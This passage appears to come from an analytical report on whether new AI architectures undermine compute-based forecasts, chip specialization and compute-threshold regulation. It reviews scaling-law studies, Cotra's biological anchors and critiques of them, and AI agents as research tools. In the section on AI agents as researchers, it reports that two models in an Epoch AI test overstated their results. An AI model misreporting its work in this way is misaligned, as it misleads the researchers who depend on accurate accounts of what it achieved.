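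Two other simplifications make the specialized chip look worse. Old architectures keep some value after they are displaced, as Google was still serving many recurrent networks in early 2020. The displacement rate of 20 per cent a year may also be too high. One full displacement in language models since 2012 would suggest a rate closer to 7 per cent, which lowers the advantage needed to 1.4 even with a three-year delay. It is unclear how to count hybrids, but a chip that could run only full attention could not have run them.

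A newer model can make a chip like the HC1 obsolete, and new models appear far more often than new architectures. If customers had a 60 per cent chance each year of switching to a newer model, a chip that arrived two months after its model would need an advantage of 2.9. A delay of six months, which includes manufacturing, would raise that to 3.9. At the HC1's actual delay of 19 months, it would be 10.5, about the speed advantage that Taalas claims. Taalas's business thus depends on its short design cycle at least as much as on its fast chips. *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), by the analyst firm Futurum, argues that AMD paid partly for this short cycle, at a time when AI agents that operate chip-design software are making it much cheaper to start a new chip.

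It is too early to put OpenAI's nine months in the first column of the table, because they end at tape-out. The two to three years that Jouppi and colleagues give for an accelerator also include manufacturing and deployment, which AI tools shorten less. In late August 2026, Jalapeño was running in OpenAI's labs. Etched needed three years to deliver its first rack, and Uberti says only that the next "will be much faster". Faster design would also help the makers of general chips, who could support a new kind of layer sooner and leave specialized chips with a smaller advantage.

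## How much of AI's progress came from new architectures

A chip that can't run the next architecture is a serious loss only if that architecture is much better than the old one. Researchers usually measure this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new network needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training to match an old one that took 10²¹, the gain is 10. Multiplying the compute a developer uses by this gain gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to match the new network's performance.

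### Offset and exponent

A single number describes the gain only if small and large models benefit equally, and scaling laws show when they do. Part of a model's error remains however long it trains. The rest falls roughly as a power of training compute C, with a coefficient and an exponent that depend on the method:

```
old method    error = A × C^(-a)
new method    error = B × C^(-b)
```

Suppose the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same error with C′. Then B × C′^(-b) = A × C^(-a), and solving for C′ gives

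C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C, the old method's compute, is zero and the gain is constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods are then parallel lines. If b is larger than a, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. One experiment found a = 0.067 and b = 0.093 for LSTMs and Transformers, so the power of C, 1 − a/b, is 0.28. A tenfold increase in C then multiplies the gain by 1.9, so a gain of 3 at 10¹⁷ FLOP becomes about 75 at 10²² FLOP. In terms of the new method's compute, the power is b/a − 1, or 0.39.

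### Images and language, 2012 to 2023

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means that the requirement halved about every 16 months. The gain has two factors:

| Network | Reduction in passes through the training images | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total gain |
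|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data. Much of the 44-fold gain came from architecture, such as sparser connections and shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Some came from using a network of the right size. Shrinking an existing design to suit the easy target gave a 2.1-fold gain. The total also depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold.

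Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 25-fold gain available by 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs since 2012, and cautiously concluded that effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. They also calculated that the Transformer matched a recurrent translation system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, and Google's GNMT with nine times less.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 published models from 2012 to 2023 rather than retraining a decade of models, which would have cost far more. In their formula, each year of progress has the same effect as giving a model more parameters and more data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

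That rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. Ho's team called the extrapolation naive and noted that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

Ho's team estimated a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer alone, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Later work attributes a figure of 60 for the Transformer to Ho's team, which is close to a translation result from Hernandez and Brown that the team's preprint cites. The other four-fifths didn't all come from architecture, because the formula includes anything that improved with time, such as cleaner training text.

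### Whitfill's correction

The formula also assumes that everyone training a model in the same year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with better methods may need less data to beat its rivals. Data then looks less useful in the published record than it is, and the fitted formula overestimates how much of the improvement came from methods getting better over time.

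Whitfill points to a large mismatch in the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho's fit. The estimated rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so it could be about nine times too high. The correction compounds because it applies to the yearly rate. If it held for all of the progress, the 22,000 figure would shrink to its ninth root, about 3.

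That result is hard to believe, and Whitfill calls the argument a first pass. Ho's team attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent or 93 per cent, depending on how methods and data were correlated. The objection makes the 22,000 figure a weak basis for any claim about architecture. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the compute.

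### Gains that need scale and gains that do not

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention as improvements that help mainly at large scale. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts models about a sevenfold gain. They classed layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), FlashAttention and rotary encoding (which marks each token's position) as improvements that help at every scale.

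On scaled-down versions of GPT-2, the methods expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. The methods expected to need large scale made the smaller models worse, but the loss disappeared as the models grew.

The estimates are rough. The upper figure for the Transformer comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which combines the answers of several convolutional networks and uses several times the compute of one. FlashAttention saves time but not arithmetic, so its part of the 3.5 can't be a saving of FLOP. Matching an older method is also weak evidence that a new one will do much better later. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the work, team member Josephson (2025) acknowledges that the sorting relied partly on the literature and that the test models had only about 165 million parameters. Showing that a gain grows with size required training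 an old and a new architecture at many sizes and comparing the slopes.

### LSTMs and Transformers side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this at MIT on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The figures here come from the paper's current version. According to a forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, the total was 6,930 in an earlier version and is 3,360 in the current one.

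The experiments started from a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, with one component at a time replaced by an older one. Moving the normalization step to where modern models have it improved the result by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for a newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), 1.44 for rotary encoding and 1.17 for a newer element-wise function. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

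Multiplying the gains from individual changes overstates their joint effect. For the changes made since the first Transformers, multiplication predicted a gain by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. With the step from the LSTM to the Transformer included, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping a single part would then exaggerate how much that part contributed.

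They then trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a power law to each type of model. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

These exponents imply that the Transformer's lead should grow as the error falls, and it did. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as the removable part of the error fell from 3.4 to 2.5. By the formula above, an LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times as much compute to make that reduction. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of 98^0.28, or about 3.6, which would bring it from 7.9 to about 28.

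The larger figures are extrapolations. At the compute levels of 2017, the gain would be about 77. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total of 3,360:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The top two rows make up the 88 per cent that the paper attributes to changes whose gains depend on scale. The second row is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data, and it leaves the architecture the same. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of their extra compute into more parameters, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally.

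On this account, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas after 2017 was one idea becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of changes gives only about a 20-fold gain. The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison, so effective compute is meaningful only when that method is named. Mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute gain about 63 per cent a year on the LSTM, but they make no progress against an ordinary Transformer because the paper assumes a constant twofold gain over it.

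### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest LSTM in the experiments took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The paper's compute budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still modest, as Llama 3 70B took almost 500 times as much a year later. The fitted curves come close to the published gains if this budget is the Transformer's. An LSTM of the same quality would then need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times as much as any LSTM in the experiments.

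Small errors in the slope greatly change the total when the curve is extrapolated this far. The total would be 485 if the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 per cent larger, even with the curve fixed to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two large changes would still account for most of the total in either case. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho described an earlier version's projection across five orders of magnitude as heroic.

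The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. It had one layer, whereas Baidu had trained recurrent networks with 48. Gundlach's team found that two layers did worse at every size they tested, but all of those models were small. Training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which limits what it can learn about longer passages. Researchers have also spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. On the other hand, the test texts were only 128 tokens long, too short to show the Transformer's advantage on long texts. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

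### Evidence that architecture matters little

Other studies found that better architectures lower the error by a constant factor but don't change how steeply it falls as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found this within each field it examined, across many kinds of network.

In 2023 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks for images using up to 110,000 TPU v4 core-hours. Their best network reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. The Transformer's large lead in language therefore does not extend to images.

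Tay and colleagues' 2022 comparison of ten architectures supports the opposite conclusion, although it is sometimes grouped with these studies. They found that architectures scale differently and that the best one at a small size may not be the best at a larger one. In a 2021 study of speech models, which Gundlach's team cites, Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper scaling slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

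Part of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each study varied. Hestness and colleagues measured error against the amount of data, and Gundlach's team measured it against compute. Suppose the removable error is A/N^p + B/D^d for N parameters and D training tokens. With compute split in the best way between the two, the error falls with compute at an exponent of

p × d / (p + d)

Two architectures with the same data exponent, d = 0.28, but with p at 0.34 and 0.17 would have compute exponents of 0.15 and 0.11. Their curves would look parallel in the study that measured scaling with data and diverge in the one that measured scaling with compute. Hestness and colleagues also trained only recurrent language models, so they did not test the change that mattered most in Gundlach's results.

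The results are also consistent with each other if most new designs have nearly the same slope as their predecessors and the step from recurrence to attention in language was an exception. The slopes of the old and new Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, support this. Even that small difference, if real, would multiply the newer model's gain by about 1.6 over five orders of magnitude, so the slopes can safely be treated as equal only within the tested range.

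All these gains are measured in FLOP, so they leave out the time that chips spent idle while running LSTMs. Ho's team also notes that its estimate of 7.2 may understate the Transformer's importance if the design made it practical to use far more compute. For chips, this increase in usable compute may have mattered more than the savings in FLOP.

### Measurements from 2026

In the newest experiments, data contributed more than architecture. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data produced a gain of 12.0, and better recipes produced a gain of 3.7. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the result agrees with Gundlach's finding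 that changes to the model after the Transformer added little at small scale.

Patel and Han also report that the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, so the combined gain again fell short of the product, although Patel and Han describe the effects of recipe and data as mostly independent. They add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

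The two experiments disagree about the size of the data gain. Gundlach's team took a factor of at most 3 from the literature and left it out of its total. The team measured error in predicting ordinary web text, which can miss improvements on useful tasks, as noted in the forum comment quoted above. Patel and Han's benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, may favour text collections that resemble them. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge had already argued that data explained most of the gains, while noting that large developers had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes.

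*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad knowledge test. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient, but the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Architecture can explain little of that spread, since nearly all the models were Transformers. Whitfill's objection also applies to this study. The study isn't fully independent of the others, because Neil Thompson also co-wrote Ho's and Gundlach's papers.

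Mixture-of-experts models are the main reason to think that architecture has contributed more since 2017 than these studies suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute. The papers disagree about its size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. Replacing Gundlach's factor of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800, roughly half of Ho's 22,000.

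Widely quoted yearly rates do not separate these causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency a year, alongside fivefold growth in training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separately lists the part of progress that does not depend on scale and finds it much lower than the other measures. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but this includes post-training, and Ho attributes much of the progress to data. Forecasts that extend such a rate at constant compute may therefore be too high.

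## Whether new architectures break compute-based forecasts, 2018 to 2026

Anyone who forecasts AI progress from compute has to assume that future methods will use compute in roughly the way present ones do. A new architecture could make that assumption slightly wrong, by achieving more with each FLOP than expected, or completely wrong, by needing so little compute that compute is no longer the right quantity to track.

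### Two forecasts, and where architecture enters them

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes a trend in training compute but gives no target for it to reach. OpenAI estimated the compute used to train well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, in 2017. Over that period, the compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. The trend showed no visible break across convolutional networks, LSTMs and game-playing systems. Methods affected it mainly by changing how many chips could usefully work in parallel. Between 2014 and 2016, for example, large training runs used 10 to 100 GPUs because adding more brought diminishing returns, and techniques such as very large batches later raised that limit.

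The growth trend that OpenAI identified in training compute stopped almost at once, although OpenAI had thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute of the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Cost, which OpenAI had named as the eventual limit, is a more likely cause of the slowdown than architecture, since the Transformer made it easier to use many chips at once. Growth later resumed at a slower rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, or a doubling about every six months.

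A trend line can't date a capability, because it contains no estimate of how much compute the capability needs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supplied one. Working for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast date is the year in which the first of these quantities reaches the second:

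effective compute = spending on a training run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020

required compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is a second of thinking or acting at human speed. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. P is the number of parameters. K and α come from scaling laws and determine how many horizons of data training needs.

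Cotra based F, the model's FLOP per second of experience, on the human brain. She set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain, partly to allow for the state of architectures in 2020. She estimated P, the number of parameters, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ from existing networks, which do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. H, the horizon length, ranged from one second to several years, so the median training requirement ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Even at the lower figure, the model would get 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or 32 million years.

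Other anchors used the computation done by evolution, the size of the human genome and the experience of one lifetime. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the chance that they were all far too low. Cotra (2022) recalled the result as a median of about 2050, with a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

Cotra's forecast therefore makes assumptions about architecture in the adjustment to the brain estimate, the ratio of FLOP to parameters, the scaling law for data and the efficiency gain. Mixture-of-experts models have since fallen far below Cotra's range for the ratio of FLOP to parameters. DeepSeek-V3 does about 0.11 FLOP per parameter for each token, and Kimi K3.1 Pro does about 0.07. Cotra had mentioned this possibility, citing Google's GShard. The error in the ratio mattered less than its size suggests. The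 formula calls for more data when a model has more parameters, but DeepSeek trained V3 on slightly less text than Meta used for Llama 3 70B, which has about a tenth as many parameters.

Cotra assumed that efficiency gains would halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years, a gain of about 30 per cent a year. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's halving every 16 months because researchers could work directly on improving efficiency on an image benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three main ones.

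### The case that the anchors say little

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the method was wrong whatever numbers went into it. In his view, the date AI arrives depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these as a curve. He compared the method to predicting AI from energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently. He argued that they will also use computation differently, so the brain's FLOP count is an equally poor guide.

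Cotra's efficiency term is meant to cover better methods, but Yudkowsky tested it against the past. If requirements halve every two to three years, a recurrent or convolutional network from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. The methods of 2006 should have matched any result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute, though in 2006 networks more than a few layers deep did not train properly. If a method stops improving however much compute it gets, no amount of extra compute will let it match its successor.

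The result of the GPT-2 test supports Yudkowsky's view. Gundlach and colleagues' curves show a roughly 77-fold gain for the Transformer over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, nearly 40 times the gain Cotra's rate implies.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different, "brain-like" learning algorithm will. The argument starts from the human cortex, which Byrnes regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. A small genome specifies this algorithm, which has learned everything from farming to rocketry without being redesigned. Since nobody knows how it works, Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful algorithm is still undiscovered.

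Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained from scratch on about one gaming GPU. A card that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Training Llama 3 70B took 2,000 times as much, and the lowest of Cotra's medians is about 3 billion times as much. If Byrnes is right, enough hardware has been on sale for years, and the date depends on when somebody has the idea. Projections of spending and chip prices don't help predict that.

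The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that it would run on one graphics card. Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is ten times that card's speed. The objection still holds, because twenty years at Cotra's rate comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Cotra's main estimates are so large because they assume that a machine needs millions of years of experience where a person needs twenty, and a new learning algorithm might remove that need.

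### Replies from the trends

Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions the report does not make about how transformative AI will arrive. In another essay, Karnofsky argued that the anchors bound the date rather than pinpoint it. On this reading, an architecture that needs less compute would not undermine the forecast, because the forecast gives the date by which brute force would be enough. Yudkowsky answered that even an upper bound assumes that the scaled-up architecture works, which he doubted. He conceded a tension in his own position, since he had called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late.

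Defenders of trend-based forecasts can also argue that past trends already include changes of architecture. The efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues measured cover the years in which the Transformer replaced the LSTM, so extending them allows for occasional further replacements. But language models have had only one full replacement since 2012, a rate of about 7 per cent a year. If each replacement were worth 352-fold, the figure Gundlach and colleagues give for the Transformer at 2023 budgets, the average contribution would be about 1.5-fold a year. In any given decade, however, there would be about an even chance of no replacement at all, and otherwise a jump of several hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that progress comes more in jumps than smooth exponential trends suggest.

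Large compute budgets have mattered more for testing new architectures than for discovering them. Google developed the Transformer, but the runs that established it needed only eight GPUs, and AlexNet needed two. MiniMax, however, found its hybrid model's weakness in reasoning only at larger scale. These cases weaken another reply, that compute remains a fair proxy for progress because new architectures come from the organisations with the most compute.

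Forethought adds that bigger budgets make some discoveries hard to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold at today's scale. This argument is weak against Byrnes, who expects an algorithm whose advantage would be clear without a large budget.

### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

In 2025 John Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold annual growth, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold. On a log scale, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the underestimate. With Epoch's numbers, the date forecast by Davidson's model moves from 2043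 to 2030.

Alexander describes a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude in the forecast. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at constant growth rates. It leaves out Cotra's changing rates, so it does not reproduce the report's median.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Efficiency gain per year | Source of the efficiency rate | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | Cotra, with Cotra's compute growth | 22 |
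| 3.6 | 1.3 | Cotra | 18 |
| 3.6 | 1.57 | Patel and Han | 16 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | Epoch AI | 12 |
| 3.6 | 10 | Ho's best guess | 8 |

At Epoch's rates, a new architecture that brought another 352-fold gain would shorten the forecast wait of 12 years by only about two and a half years. To break the forecast, it would have to keep raising the yearly rate or, as Byrnes expects, remove most of the 12 orders of magnitude at once.

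Alexander attributes the miss to Cotra's reliance on AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target on which researchers had already made the easy gains. But the threefold rate may also be the wrong correction, because Ho's data begin in 2012 and include the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Cotra's requirement assumed the architectures of 2020, when Transformers were already standard, so the relevant gain is over a Transformer.

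In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes estimates that changes to architecture, optimizers and the like have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself. That is about 30 per cent a year, the rate Cotra assumed. As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware and 8 from better data, which would make architecture a modest part of the total.

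So Cotra underestimated the overall gain in efficiency, but perhaps not the part that came from architecture. The rest could have come from data and new kinds of training, or Cotra's estimate of the compute required could have been too high. Estimates of the overall gain still differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for developers matching capabilities that others have already reached.

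Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. In 2021 he did not expect mixture-of-experts models to succeed, and they now dominate. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has scaled the exact GPT-3 design that far, but its close descendants did not level off. Alexander finds no change since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. But Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on when AI would arrive. He had reasoned that it would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded early or because people looking for a method that needed less compute found one, and the first of these happened.

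### Whether capability trends bent

If new architectures disrupt progress, the trend in a broad measure of capability should change when they arrive. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI, combines 59 benchmarks beginning in 2023. It therefore can't show the Transformer's effect, but it covers the spread of mixture-of-experts and hybrid models.

DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and compressed cache did not obviously break compute-based forecasts. Epoch AI describes them as typical of a pattern in which models become three times cheaper to develop each year. The clearer change came with reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI (2026) reported that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating, "propped up by" reasoning models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute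 Slowdowns* (2025) reports that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Alexander dates a bend in this trend to about 2024, and in November 2026 the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Reasoning training changes what developers train a model to do and how many tokens it writes, but it leaves the network's layers unchanged, so it counts as a change of method rather than architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, about one year of growth at Epoch's rate. It also increases the compute needed for each answer, which is still a problem for forecasters because Cotra's equation has no term for compute used in answering.

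The index provides little information about hybrids, because those with published designs are mostly open-weight models that trail the frontier, and the leading companies keep their architectures secret. *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend. Outsiders cannot tell whether architecture, data, compute or training was responsible.

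### Progress with frozen compute

If a shortage of chips or power stopped the growth of compute, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, provided that efficiency gains come from a steady supply of ideas that help equally at every scale. If the gains depend on scale, part of that growth would stop too.

Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how much the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on compute growth. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. The gain would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Byrnes's estimate of less than tenfold since 2018 would mean a doubling about every two and a half years.

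These figures don't transfer directly to the frontier, where training runs use millions of times more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought points out that dependence on scale can also be a reason to expect more algorithmic progress, because each increase in compute may reveal algorithms that were useless or went unnoticed at smaller scales. If training runs grew from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP and compute then stopped growing, researchers might have many untried ideas that work only at that scale. The past rate of progress could therefore be too high or too low as a forecast.

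Reasoning training may be an example of such an algorithm. It reinforces successful attempts, so it can only improve a model that already succeeds some of the time. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training varies with compute.

If compute stopped growing, this would also limit experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this by making algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for research, so a slowdown in compute growth delays capabilities both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster on the same hardware.

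### AI agents as architecture researchers

That possibility depends on whether AI agents can invent methods, not just implement them. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had prior knowledge of the human method.

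By contrast, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The two results are compatible because agents can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the main ideas. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

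How much AI agents can speed up the search for better architectures depends largely on how much compute they need to recognise a good idea. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about eightfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can do in roughly a second, so an agent could have spotted it with tiny experiments. The better balance of parameters and data that DeepMind found in 2022 made almost no difference below about 10²⁰ FLOP. Agents can therefore search quickly for changes that help at small sizes, but they need the same scarce compute as people to find changes that help only at large sizes.

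Agents may also help unusual architectures, and more reliably, by writing the kernels they need. A lack of such kernels held back capsule networks. If agents also shorten chip design, chips suited to a new architecture could arrive sooner.

Byrnes expects language models to be at most a useful tool in finding the next paradigm. He had cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a simple idea can be very hard to find. An AI-assisted proof in November 2026 is consistent with that point but makes his low expectations of AI's ability to make discoveries harder to defend.

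### What would separate the views

The most direct test of whether a new architecture breaks these forecasts is to train it and a good Transformer at several sizes on the same data. If the new architecture's scaling curve is steeper over three or four orders of magnitude, the change would resemble the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, and extrapolations from present models would underestimate the rate of progress. Parallel curves would support the existing trends. Most published comparisons of hybrids so far report results at only one or two sizes.

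A pause in compute growth would be just as informative. If new models trained on fixed budgets and similar data still became three times as efficient each year, ideas rather than scale would be driving progress. Efficiency gains of only 30 or 50 per cent a year would support Gundlach's account and make compute-based forecasts more trustworthy.

If agents proposed an architecture they had not seen before, and it kept its advantage in a large training run, that would be evidence that agents can discover better architectures. Better scores on tasks whose answers are in the training data would be weak evidence.

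Byrnes's view is the hardest to test in advance. It would gain support if a system trained on a few GPUs, without large amounts of human text, learned something that language models cannot. But Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive result and superintelligence. He too predicts steady trends until then, so if they continue, that is weak evidence against his view.

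## Legal thresholds measured in training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. Most have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. With an architecture that needs less compute to reach the same capability, a developer could therefore train a capable model without crossing the threshold.

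### The thresholds in December 2026

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set an early threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the US thresholds now in law come from three states.

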